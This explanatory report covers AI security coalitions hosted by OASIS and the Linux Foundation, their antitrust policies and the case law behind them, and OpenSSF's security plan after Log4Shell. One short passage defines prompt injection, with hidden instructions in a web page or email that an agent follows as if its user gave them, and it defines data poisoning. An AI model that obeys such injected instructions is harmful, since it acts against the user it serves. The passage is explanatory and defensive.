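# AI security coalitions hosted by open-source and standards foundations

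## Why rival firms put joint work inside a neutral foundation

AI security coalitions are groups of companies, many of them direct competitors, that work together to protect AI systems and the software those systems run on. They publish guidance, write shared code, agree on technical standards and warn each other about flaws. Most work inside a host foundation instead of forming their own corporation. The host is a nonprofit that provides a joint project's legal home, policies, staff and accounts. Two American nonprofits do much of this hosting: OASIS Open, a standards consortium, and the Linux Foundation, an open-source foundation that is also a trade association.

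A coalition that joins a host foundation uses the foundation's bank account and takes on its rules. Lawyers drafted most of those rules for ordinary software and standards projects. It is harder to judge whether they also suit work on the gravest risks from AI, and the answer depends on what the rules were meant to do.

### What the host supplies

Suppose four AI companies want to publish a common guide to securing AI agents. A group that isn't a legal entity cannot easily sign contracts, open a bank account or register a trademark, so one of the four would have to do these things for the rest. Its rivals would then have to trust it to hold the money and own the project's name. A host foundation holds both instead. It can also employ a project manager, pay the bills and keep the trademark safe when a founding company loses interest or is bought.

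The host also supplies legal terms and policies that the companies' lawyers already know. OASIS members accept its antitrust guidelines, bylaws and intellectual property policy as part of the membership agreement. OASIS Open's *Policies & Guidelines* page lists more than two dozen other documents, on subjects including committee procedure, trademarks, whistleblowing and the handling of reported vulnerabilities. The Linux Foundation has eleven standing policies, including ones on antitrust, security and trademarks. OASIS also sells Foundation-as-a-Service to groups that want their own foundation. According to OASIS Open's *About Us* page, it provides the infrastructure and acts as fiscal agent, handling the new foundation's money.

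Licensing is a large part of what a foundation provides. When an engineer at one company adds text or code to a shared project, the other companies need to know that they may use the result. Many projects settle this with a contributor licence agreement (CLA), a signed promise that the contribution carries the project's licence. The Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports that the foundation's software platform added 304 corporate and 6,126 individual CLA signatures in 2025 and hosted 20,728 meetings. Few companies would want to negotiate each of those agreements from scratch.

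Rudin (2026), in *Coffee & Standards*, a handbook that grew out of training sessions for lawyers at Microsoft, argues that a technically weaker agreement that everyone trusts can achieve more than an airtight one that nobody recognises. The drawback, he says, is that clauses pass from one organisation to another until no one remembers what problem they solved. Rudin is a Microsoft lawyer who has helped shape the policies of many of these bodies, so he is not a detached judge of them, but that makes his admission about lost context more telling.

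### OASIS Open and the Linux Foundation

OASIS began in 1993 as SGML Open, a consortium of vendors and users of a document markup language, and took its present name in 1998. It is a Pennsylvania nonprofit corporation whose members elect a board of at most eleven directors. OASIS Open's *Amended and Restated Bylaws* limit each member organisation to one representative on the board at a time. At the end of 2024, OASIS had 180 voting members, 80 individual members, more than 2,000 participants and 48 technical committees, according to OASIS Open's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). It also ran six Open Projects, which develop code and documents under open licences. One is the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI).

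OASIS is a small organisation. It took in about $2.2 million in 2024, a third of it from sponsors of Open Projects, or about $4.6 million including the associated foundations whose accounts it combines with its own. Its staff list has about a dozen people, including a general counsel and, since 2025, a programme manager who works only on CoSAI.

The Linux Foundation forecast revenue of $311 million for 2025, roughly 67 times the combined OASIS figure, and expected to spend $182 million on project support. It serves nearly 1,500 project communities. Its annual report gives 2,126 members in one place and more than 1,400 member companies in another. The foundation is an Oregon nonprofit mutual benefit corporation, and under its *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2024) its purpose is to support, promote, protect and standardise Linux and other open-source technologies. Each company in the top membership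 class, Platinum, may appoint a director, up to a total of twenty directors. In 2025 the directors included employees of Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Huawei. The foundation is therefore neutral in the sense that rivals share the board and no single one controls it.

Both organisations fall under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which exempts business leagues and chambers of commerce from income tax. Unlike a charity under section 501(c)(3), which has to serve the public, a business league may serve the common interests of an industry, so long as it does not pay out its earnings to members or other insiders. Security work fits this well enough, since every company that relies on a piece of software benefits when somebody fixes it. The fit is less obvious for work that would mainly benefit people outside the industry or reduce members' sales.

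Governments can also take part. OASIS's list of technical committee contributors for 2024 includes the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. At the Linux Foundation, government and nonprofit bodies can join only as Associates, who cannot vote.

### Why an agreement among competitors is suspect

US antitrust law presumes that buyers do best when each seller makes its business decisions alone. Two AI companies that separately settle on $20 a month for a subscription are still competing, but if they agree on that price, customers lose the chance that either would have charged less. The same reasoning applies to agreements about which customers to serve, which features to leave out and whom to admit to a standards group. ConsortiumInfo.org, a reference site that the law firm Gesmer Updegrove sponsors, warns in *Laws,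 Cases and Regulations* that antitrust risk is inherent in any consortium, because its members are almost always competitors or potential competitors.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal outright, or "per se". Competitors who fix prices, divide up a market, limit production or jointly boycott a rival, supplier or customer break the law whatever their motive. Courts judge most other conduct under the "rule of reason", looking at the facts, including how much of the market the participants control, and asking whether the benefits justify the harm to competition. A shared method for testing whether attackers can hijack an AI agent would almost certainly be judged under the rule of reason. A pact that barred companies from selling an agent until their competitors approved it would be open to the argument that it is illegal per se.

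Standard-setting generally survives antitrust challenges. In *Consolidated Metal Products v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), a federal appeals court held that a trade association is not by its nature a "walking conspiracy" and that setting standards is a legitimate part of its work. But judges consider how a group reached its decision as well as what it decided. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a manufacturer wanted the national electrical code to permit plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires, where the code allowed only steel. Members of the steel industry packed the standards body's meeting with sympathisers and voted the proposal down. The Supreme Court sided with the plastics manufacturer, even though the vote took place within a respected organisation with its own rules.

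The liable party in *Allied Tube* was a steel conduit maker, but an association can be liable too, because its rules are often just a written agreement among its members. The Indiana Federation of Dentists had its members promise to withhold patients' x-rays from insurance companies. In 1986, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because the promise did not target a competitor. It weighed the federation's market power and the fact that the rule was compulsory, and found that the federation itself had broken the law. An association may also be liable for its volunteers' actions. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Court held a standards society liable after committee volunteers with ties to one manufacturer used the society's authority to discredit a competitor's boiler safety device.

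Criminal antitrust convictions can bring fines for the consortium and its members and prison for individuals, and a court can order a consortium to disband. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. A consortium that notifies the Justice Department under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, and meets its other conditions, can limit damages to the actual loss, but the conduct is still unlawful. Federal action against consortia has been extremely rare, according to *Laws, Cases and Regulations*, which attributes this to their careful self-monitoring. The text is about two decades old, so it is better evidence of legal doctrine than of how agencies enforce it today.

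US antitrust regulators' attitude to collaboration among competitors is hard to judge. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines on such collaboration that they had issued in 2000. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), the agencies argued that the guidelines failed to account for technologies such as AI and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in statute. In February 2026, under a new administration, the two agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing the guidelines and criticised the withdrawal for leaving businesses without guidance.

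This makes a host with settled procedures more valuable. Open notice of meetings, fair votes and a right of appeal help show that a group chose a standard on its merits, and Rudin lists antitrust protection among the benefits of due process. Both foundations also have written antitrust policies that restrict what competitors may discuss. These safeguards don't confer immunity, and a price-fixing agreement made at a foundation's meeting is still illegal.

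### Coordinated disclosure and embargo

Some joint work has to stay secret for a while. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of Java programs use to record events. An attacker who got a specially written line of text into a program's log could take over the machine. The engineer reported the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j. Telling those who can fix a software flaw before telling the public is called coordinated disclosure, and the agreed period of silence while they prepare the fix is called an embargo. The Log4j embargo broke early when attack code appeared in public on 9 December, about a day before the repaired version was generally available. Companies around the world had to patch while attackers were already scanning for victims. Even when an embargo holds, someone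 must make the awkward choice of which companies hear early, because those companies can protect their own customers first.

### AI security and frontier AI risk

Ordinary AI security means protecting an AI system from attackers. A thief may steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces. An attacker may poison the training data to make the finished model misbehave in ways the attacker chose. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and an AI agent that reads the page or email follows them as if they came from its user. CoSAI's stated work is on this kind of security. Its participants share practices for deploying AI securely and collaborate on security research.

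Frontier AI risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable AI models, through misuse or loss of control. Misuse includes using a model to help make a biological weapon. Loss of control means that a model acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. A useful test for this kind of risk is whether the danger would remain without a security breach. For example, a paying customer might get a model to explain how to culture a pathogen even if the company guarded the model's weights perfectly, kept its training data clean and blocked every injected prompt.

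Security work and frontier-risk work overlap somewhat, since anyone who steals the weights of a dangerous model can remove its safeguards. But the remedies tend to differ. Advice on prompt injection does more good the more widely it spreads, which suits foundations that exist to publish. Work on frontier risk may call for holding a model back, or for sharing information that could help cause serious harm with only a small group. An agreement among competitors to hold models back looks on its face like a limit on production.

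In September 2026, four leading AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, faced an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", a way for incumbents to keep challengers out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and an antitrust shield at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

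Not everyone thinks an exemption is necessary. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already offers several routes for collective safety work, with varying degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether courts could treat a joint slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or whether it needs special protection. Miller's view seems right for testing methods and security guidance. But an agreement about the pace of development is much closer to what courts condemn outright, and a foundation's standard antitrust policy cannot change that.

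### The six coalitions

The coalitions vary widely in age and in what they do. The oldest, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), predates the AI boom and deals mainly with the open-source software that AI systems and nearly all other software depend on. In its annual review, OpenSSF (2025) counted more than 270 active contributors from 112 organisations. The AI Alliance differs from the others in legal form because its founders set up their own nonprofit corporations.

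| Coalition | Start, host and legal form | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF | August 2020; Linux Foundation; a project of the foundation | Improve the security of open-source software |
| AI Alliance | December 2023; no outside host; two nonprofit corporations of its own | Promote open development of AI |
| CoSAI | July 2024; OASIS Open; an Open Project | Share practices for secure AI and collaborate on security research |
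| Agentic AI Foundation | December 2025; Linux Foundation; a directed fund, with its own budget and governing board but no separate corporation | Maintain open standards for how AI agents reach tools and data |
| Akrites | Foundation-hosted coalition | Handle confidential reports of software vulnerabilities |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Foundation-hosted coalition | Exchange information about AI security incidents |

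## The antitrust policies of the Linux Foundation and OASIS

Both host foundations have a written antitrust policy, and each coalition works under its host's policy. The Linux Foundation's board last amended its policy on 27 October 2007. OASIS's directors adopted its one-page policy in February 2008. Both texts predate the AI coalitions by more than a decade.

### The Linux Foundation's policy

The Linux Foundation's *Antitrust Policy* applies to the foundation's members, staff, consultants and directors, and to anyone who joins a working group. All of them must make their best reasonable efforts to follow it. Its rules are grouped under membership, the conduct of meetings, and the setting of standards.

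Membership must be open on reasonable terms to any person or organisation that meets the criteria in the bylaws. The foundation should not reject a qualified applicant for an anticompetitive purpose, or simply to deny the applicant the benefits of membership. If members receive a report, and going without it would put non-members at a significant economic or competitive disadvantage, the foundation must also offer it to non-members on reasonable terms, which can include a fee. This rule probably was not written with early warnings about software flaws in mind, but going without such warnings is plainly harmful, so the rule matters for a coalition like Akrites.

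At meetings, on calls and in other forums, participants may not discuss:

- a company's own prices, discounts, margins or terms of sale
- pricing across the industry
- changes in the industry's production, capacity or inventories
- bids and plans to bid
- a company's plans for the design, production, marketing or introduction dates of particular products
- suppliers, where the talk might shut them out of a market or affect how firms treat them
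- customers, where the talk might affect how firms treat them
- what it costs a company to buy, develop or make a product
- market shares
- confidential or otherwise sensitive business plans

The ban applies "in fact or appearance", so a harmless conversation that looks like collusion also breaks the policy. The entry for development costs would arguably cover what a company spends on testing a model before release. Product plans include the characteristics and launch dates of unreleased products, such as what an AI company's next model can do and when customers will get it.

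Participants must also keep to a prepared agenda, insist on accurate minutes that go to everyone, understand what their committee has authority to do, and take antitrust questions to their own lawyers. When a discussion appears to break the rules, they must protest, leave if it continues, and either have the protest minuted or report it to the foundation's lawyer. This is probably the hardest duty in practice, because employers send engineers to get along with the other companies.

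Under the third heading, the policy calls standards and specifications "requirements", although nobody has to adopt one. Members may not agree among themselves to shun a competing specification, and they may not try, even indirectly, to stop a firm from making or selling a product that doesn't conform. Before a working group adopts a requirement, the foundation must publish the draft on its website for a reasonable period, and the group must consider comments from anyone affected, including non-members. The group should choose requirements based on technical quality and users' needs, and it may not standardise licence or sales terms.

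Contributors may not put confidential or proprietary information into a requirement unless another foundation policy allows it. A finished requirement also can't depend on anything that users would need a third party's permission to use. These limits suit a document that anyone may read and use, but are awkward for a safety test whose questions must stay secret so that nobody trains a model on the answers.

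Much of this part of the policy, read literally, does not cover AI. It defines requirements as standards and specifications for "Linux-based products", and a protocol that connects an AI agent to a database is not such a product. The foundation now hosts far more than Linux but has not updated the definition. A careful lawyer would still tell an AI project to publish drafts and take comments, because the court decisions behind those rules are not specific to Linux.

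### How hosted projects inherit it

Most engineers see the policy as a few lines at the top of a meeting agenda. LF Decentralized Trust, the foundation's home for blockchain projects, posts a version of the usual text under the title *Anti-trust Policy Notice & Code of Conduct* of the Linux Foundation. The notice contains a reminder that competitors are in the meeting, a request to keep to the agenda and a reference to the full policy. Anyone with a question can ask their company's lawyers, and members can also contact Andrew Updegrove, whose law firm advises the foundation. At Trust Over IP, a digital-identity project, the first five minutes of the meeting cover the notice, starting the recording, introducing new members and reviewing the agenda.

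The Linux Foundation policy lists ten barred topics, but a preview copy of compliance slides for standards projects under that policy lists only eight. The slides merge the two entries on prices and omit the one on product plans and introduction dates. They do tell participants that the full policy applies, and the entry on confidential business plans would cover most talk about an unreleased product. Still, an engineer who had seen only the slides might not realise that a launch date is off limits.

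Linux Foundation Europe, a separate foundation under Belgian law, has its own *Antitrust Policy*. Much of the wording, including nearly all of the list of barred subjects, is identical to the Linux Foundation's policy, but several clauses differ.

| Subject | Linux Foundation | Linux Foundation Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Qualified applicants may join on reasonable terms | Technical participation is open to all who follow the rules |
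| Material for non-members | The foundation must offer it where its absence would cause significant disadvantage | No such clause |
| Barred subjects | Ten | The same ten, with changes in sources of supply added |
| Products that standards may cover | Linux-based products | Anything for use by a hosted project |
| Public comment on draft standards | Required | No such clause |
| Lawyers' review of new programmes | Required | No such clause |

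The European text fits AI projects better because it isn't tied to Linux. Its lack of a clause on non-member access may matter little for ordinary open-source work, where outsiders can already read the code and join the discussion. It would matter more for a project that gave confidential material to a closed group. The lack of a comment clause is harder to explain, since a standard can affect a company that doesn't want to assign engineers to the project writing it. A project's own charter could restore both clauses.

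### OASIS's one-page guidelines

In January 2008 a four-person committee of OASIS's board combined two earlier proposals into a one-page antitrust policy. OASIS's lawyers reviewed it, and the directors adopted it unanimously in Atlanta on 8 February, according to minutes from OASIS (2008). The directors made one change, replacing "Policy" in the title with "Guidelines". The minutes don't include a reason. Members must still follow the text, which is part of the membership agreement, and OASIS applies it to Open Projects such as CoSAI as well as to technical committees.

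According to OASIS's summary for its own employees, its *Antitrust Guidelines* prohibit discussion of product pricing, distribution methods, the division of markets, the allocation of customers or suppliers, and any other topic that competitors should not discuss. The ban also applies to social events and informal conversation. Members remain free to design, make and market their own products, and OASIS may play no part in their competitive decisions.

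Unlike the Linux Foundation's list, the OASIS list has no entry for product plans, release dates, costs or market shares. That might give CoSAI's members slightly more room to talk about unreleased systems. I doubt the difference matters much, because a cautious lawyer could easily decide that the catch-all covers launch dates.

The two hosts also differ over who has to act when a discussion raises antitrust concerns. The Linux Foundation requires participants to protest, while OASIS tells its staff to step in at once, redirect or end the discussion, and document the incident. With about a dozen employees and dozens of committees, OASIS can't have someone listening to every call, so in practice it too depends on participants to object. Its staff are also not allowed to advise members on antitrust compliance, and each member has to get its own legal advice.

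### The court decisions behind the clauses

The Linux Foundation's policy opens with a warning that a trade association can be legally responsible for its members' unauthorised acts. That rule comes from *Hydrolevel*, a 1982 case about a boiler safety device. An executive at one manufacturer sat on the relevant subcommittee of an engineering society. He helped write an inquiry to the society about the kind of device a rival sold. The subcommittee's chairman drafted the reply, which went out on the society's stationery. The reply presented the rival's device as failing the safety code, and the manufacturer's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying the device.

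The society was liable even though it had not approved the scheme. The Department of Justice's *Competition Concerns When Patents Are Incorporated into Collaboratively Set Standards*, a chapter of a 2007 report, bases the liability on "apparent authority", meaning that outsiders had good reason to think the volunteers spoke for the society. It therefore matters that participants understand what their committee may do. If a CoSAI volunteer used the coalition's name to tell customers that a competitor's agent was unsafe, OASIS could face the same kind of claim.

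In *Allied Tube*, the 1988 case about plastic conduit, steel producers packed a standards meeting without breaking the body's rules and still lost, so a host's rules alone may not protect participants. The Supreme Court objected to their "stacking" the body with people who shared their interest in restraining competition. The Court also said that safety standards can help competition if they are based on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps interested members from biasing the result. Publishing drafts, hearing outsiders and choosing on technical merit can help meet those conditions, but only if participants do so in good faith.

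The ban on obstructing non-conforming products has an older precedent. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a burner manufacturer alleged that members of the American Gas Association refused to supply gas to customers whose equipment lacked the association's approval. The Supreme Court held that such a refusal would be illegal per se. A modern equivalent might be a group of cloud companies agreeing not to run any AI model that lacked their coalition's certificate.

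A safety motive may not make an agreement that restricts competition lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the defence. At a November 2026 panel convened by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, one expert argued that the decision probably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Another panellist thought that a standards organisation could deal effectively with AI safety under existing law. The two views are compatible if the organisation's standards stay voluntary.

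### What the 1993 and 2004 statutes protect

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 extended the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which covers joint research and production, to bodies that set standards. Courts must judge a qualifying body's standards work under the rule of reason, even where they might otherwise have treated it as illegal per se. A body that also notifies the government gets the 1993 Act's limit on damages.

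The US Justice Department explained the conditions in a paper circulated as the OECD's *Competition and Intellectual Property* (2025). Filing is optional, but a body that wants the limit on damages must file within 90 days of starting an activity and describe its nature and scope. It must file again if it takes up something new or the work changes significantly. Conduct outside the notice gets no protection. The body also needs five attributes:

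- openness to interested parties
- balance, meaning that no single interest dominates
- due process, with published procedures and time to review drafts
- an appeals process
- consensus, which need not be unanimous

The Linux Foundation's antitrust policy covers openness and part of due process. It has no appeals procedure and no rule on balance, so those would have to come from a hosted project's charter or other foundation rules. The policy also doesn't mention a filing under the statute, and a company does not gain the protection merely by joining a foundation. Notices of filings appear in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, where a prospective member can check whether a host or coalition has filed.

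The 2004 Act's definition of a standards organisation excludes participating companies. A valid notice from OASIS could therefore reduce the damages OASIS owed while leaving a sponsor exposed to triple damages over the same standard. A joint research venture's notice, by contrast, can cover the companies it names.

*NSS Labs v. CrowdStrike* is probably the closest precedent for AI security. NSS Labs, which tested security products, sued several vendors and the body through which they set testing standards. The body argued that its filing spared it from per se treatment. In 2019 the Justice Department told the court that a filing was not enough and that the body had to prove it had the five attributes. The body had admitted that its membership was not balanced. A coalition of AI vendors that writes tests for its own members' products could face the same problem.

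The department also worries about groups that large technology buyers control. In its OECD paper, it argues that when such a group makes every member license patents to the others without royalties, the buyers may in effect be fixing the price of inventions at zero. The department and the US patent office raised related concerns in *Radian v. Samsung*, a patent case in which the plaintiff accused a consortium's members of shutting it out of the industry. A court may not accept these arguments, but the hosts have reason to pay attention because royalty-free use is normal in open-source projects and large companies fund many of them.

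### Official guidance in the United States and Europe

For more than 24 years, American companies could consult the collaboration guidelines that the DOJ and FTC issued in April 2000. According to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, the guidelines covered joint ventures, research agreements and exchanges of information, and described "safety zones", including one for collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market. A coalition that included most of the leading AI developers would have far exceeded that limit.

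When the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, they also argued that the text did not reflect later court decisions, according to Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment*. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented. The FTC took comments on a possible replacement until 24 April 2026 and asked which technologies, such as algorithmic pricing and data sharing, needed guidance.

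The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Most of the experts on the Chamber's November panel opposed a special exemption for AI companies that agree to slow down, but many wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. A coalition could ask for a letter without waiting for new guidelines.

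New guidelines may be no more favorable to collaborations than the 2000 guidelines. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) objected to the 2000 guidelines' suggestion that antitrust enforcement might deter useful collaborations. It also asked the agencies to write for judges and private plaintiffs as well as for businesses, which would help people sue coalitions as well as run them.

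Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. An agreement can be exempt if it improves production or promotes technical progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided that the restrictions are indispensable and do not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. The opening of Linux Foundation Europe's policy closely follows the treaty's language but omits the last two conditions.

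The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors give companies in the EU current official advice. A standard is normally lawful if anyone may take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and access to it is available on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The Commission is much stricter about exchanges of information. Competitors who share their intentions on future prices or output can break the law without any proof of harm. A company that only listens is also at risk, because European courts presume that it uses what it hears from a rival unless it publicly distances itself. The duty to protest and leave helps a company rebut that presumption.

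Meeting in California doesn't exempt a coalition from European law. Training slides from the IETF, which develops internet standards, warn that the EU, the UK, China and many other jurisdictions may act against agreements that cause harm within their borders, even if the parties made the agreements elsewhere.

### What a written policy achieves

OASIS's guidelines came up in a dispute four months after the board adopted them. On a public mailing list used to plan a committee on OpenDocument, a file format that competed with Microsoft's, one participant wrote about cutting "Monopolysoft" down to size. Robert Weir of IBM linked to the antitrust policy and objected that the group could not even discuss acting on a company's competitive position. Updegrove, writing this time as OASIS's lawyer, backed him and cited *Allied Tube*. He explained that members could compete with a vendor's standard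 but could not design one to exclude the vendor. The participant conceded that the remark had gone too far. OASIS's *Standards and Antitrust* (2008) records the exchange.

The policy worked there because Weir knew it and was willing to object in public. He could cite it, and it helped OASIS's lawyer correct the group before it made any decision. This is only one incident, and a mild one. Competitors who wanted to collude would be unlikely to do it on a public mailing list, and the Linux Foundation's policy sets out no penalty for breaking it.

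The record can also help a plaintiff, who could quote both the original remark and the correction, since the archive keeps them together. Although minutes are useful to the defence when they show a fair discussion, a plaintiff could use any that show rivals comparing launch dates.

The likelihood of such a suit is uncertain. *Laws, Cases and Regulations* describes federal action against consortia as extremely rare, while Linux Today's undated *Antitrust Laws and Open Collaboration* reports that the Justice Department has opened investigations into several standards organisations in recent years. Both can be true, since many investigations end without a case. Neither OASIS nor the Linux Foundation was a defendant in any of the court cases described here, and the September 2026 suit over an alleged AI slowdown targets four developers. However, private plaintiffs can sue without the agencies'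 approval, and *Hydrolevel* allows them to sue the host as well as its members.

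## OpenSSF and the security plan that followed Log4Shell

OpenSSF has worked under the Linux Foundation's rules since 2020, longer than any of the AI coalitions has existed. In 2022 it published a plan with a budget for each part, so its record shows how much of such a plan a foundation-hosted group of competitors carried out.

### OpenSSF before the emergency

OpenSSF began in August 2020 as the successor to the Core Infrastructure Initiative, according to Wikipedia's *Open Source Security Foundation*. The Linux Foundation had set up the initiative in 2014 after Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that much of the web relied on. OpenSSF lists GitHub, Google, IBM, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, NCC Group, the OWASP Foundation and Red Hat among its founding members. By late 2021 it offered free secure-programming training and Scorecard, a tool that automatically checks an open-source project's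 security practices.

### How Log4Shell worked

Log4Shell is the Log4j flaw whose embargo broke in early December 2021. When Log4j logged a message containing an expression in a certain format, it looked up the expression's value and inserted it into the text. One type of lookup could fetch Java objects from a directory server anywhere on the internet.

An attacker needed no password and only had to type an expression containing their own server's address into a field that a program was likely to record, such as a username box. Log4j then contacted the server, which replied with the location of some Java code, and a vulnerable program downloaded and ran that code. Apache's volunteers issued several releases that month before they had blocked every way of exploiting the flaw.

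Companies that knew where they used Log4j could easily install the fix. Many did not know, because Log4j was often inside another component of a product from an outside supplier.

### The White House meeting and the plan

On 13 January 2022, five weeks after Log4Shell became public, the White House's National Security Council brought together officials, companies and open-source foundations. They discussed how to prevent flaws, find and repair them, and get repairs to users faster. According to CyberScoop, the government also created an Open-Source Software Security Initiative and hired specialists at the cybersecurity agency CISA, although some of its work on open-source security began before Log4Shell.

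The Linux Foundation and OpenSSF convened a second summit on 12 May. More than 90 executives from 37 companies attended, according to the Linux Foundation (2022). OpenSSF released *The Open Source Software Security Mobilization Plan* (2022), whose ten parts small teams of specialists had written in a few weeks. Most of the plan's cost was salaries, at an assumed $300,000 a year for each technical post.

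| Part of the plan | First year | Second year | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Security training for developers | $4.5m | $3.5m | Running, with more than 75,000 enrolments |
| 2. Public risk dashboard for the top 10,000 components | $3.5m | $3.9m | A prototype in 2023; absent from the 2026 list of initiatives |
| 3. Digital signatures on software releases | $13m | $4m | Built and widely used |
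| 4. Rewriting critical code in safer languages | $5.5m | $2m | A guidance group; no rewriting programme on the list |
| 5. Incident response team | $2.75m | $3m | A proposal in 2023; absent from the list |
| 6. Better scanning for flaws | $15m | $11m | Partly built |
| 7. Outside audits of up to 200 projects a year | $11m | $42m | Running on a smaller scale |
| 8. Sharing data on which components matter most | $1.85m | $2.05m | Research published; no data-sharing programme on the list |
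| 9. Inventories of software components | $3.2m | Not set | Tools and a working forum |
| 10. Safer build systems and package managers | $8.1m | $8.1m | New protections at several large repositories |
| Total | $68.4m | $79.5m | |

The two totals add up to $147.9 million, which press reports rounded to $150 million. That sum leaves out the second year of the inventory work, which had no budget yet, and a one-off $10 million push on signatures that appears only in the text. The plan allowed for an error of 50 per cent in either direction, so the cost could have been from about $74 million to $222 million. The total was an estimate for possible funders, and nobody had approved it as a budget.

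Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware made the first pledges, according to FedScoop's *Tech companies put initial $30M toward securing open source software supply chain*. The pledges came to a little over $30 million, about a fifth of the plan's total cost and less than half of its first-year cost.

### What OpenSSF built

OpenSSF reports its work by working group and project, so matching results to the plan's ten parts takes some inference. The clearest success is digital signatures, which let users check who released a package and whether anyone has changed it since. Older systems required developers to guard a secret key for years, and many didn't bother. With Sigstore, a free service, a developer logs in through an existing account, receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and signs the package. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log.

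Sigstore opened for general use in October 2022. By the following summer, its log covered more than 17,000 projects, according to OpenSSF's *Secure Open Source Software Vision Brief 2023* (2023). The number of distinct identities in the log each month rose from 5–6 million in January 2025 to 14–15 million that September. The plan had a narrower target of 50 of the 200 most important projects and 1,000 of the top 10,000. The published figures don't show how many of Sigstore's users are in those groups, but adoption on this scale makes it likely that many are.

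SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) addresses tampering between the source code and the finished package. It grades how well a project protects its build process and specifies a signed record of which source and build system produced a package. Version 1.0 came out in April 2023, and npm, the main repository for JavaScript packages, adopted it. SLSA and Sigstore have both reached "graduated", OpenSSF's highest maturity level. The plan helped both projects grow, but they began in 2021, before Log4Shell became public.

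The work on package repositories also went well. Developers download components from these repositories, so one improvement can protect thousands of projects. The Python repository PyPI introduced "trusted publishing", which accepts packages directly from a project's approved build system, so projects no longer have to store a long-lived password there, where it could be stolen. The repositories for Rust, JavaScript and .NET followed in 2025. Cybersecurity Dive described the campaign to secure repositories as one of the most significant developments since early 2022.

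Attackers adapted, and in 2025 they took over maintainers' accounts and put malicious code into packages that users download billions of times a week. OpenSSF's database of malicious packages now has about 66,000 entries for npm alone.

OpenSSF counted 20,019 enrolments in its secure development courses by August 2023, and the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* put the total for all OpenSSF training at more than 75,000 in 2026. Some people who enrol may not finish, and the plan had set aside $100,000 to track how many earned certificates. The second most popular course of 2025 explains the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The course's 5,539 enrolments by late October probably reflect companies' need to comply more than new interest in secure programming.

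### What shrank or disappeared

The plan called for outside experts to audit 50 critical projects in the first year and 200 in each year after that. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists "60+ audits and engagements" for 2025, a category that includes lighter help than a full audit. The summary page also lists 52 vulnerabilities fixed, but the detailed entry for the same work describes them as 52 "issues, findings, or hardening recommendations addressed". That is a weaker result, because a hardening recommendation may not involve a vulnerability. OpenSSF repeated the stronger wording when it announced new funding in March 2026.

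The working group behind the audits had between four and six regular contributors. In the annual report, the group promised to expand in 2026, but by the middle of that year OpenSSF had archived it and moved its remaining projects to other groups. The audits may not have ended, since they can continue through grants.

The best test of automated scanning was a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, with OpenSSF as an adviser. In the 2025 final, the teams' AI systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. They found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced working repairs for 11. All seven finalists released their systems as open source. The results are good evidence that the tools work, but the competition fell far short of the plan's aim of regularly scanning the top 10,000 components and pairing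 their maintainers with paid experts.

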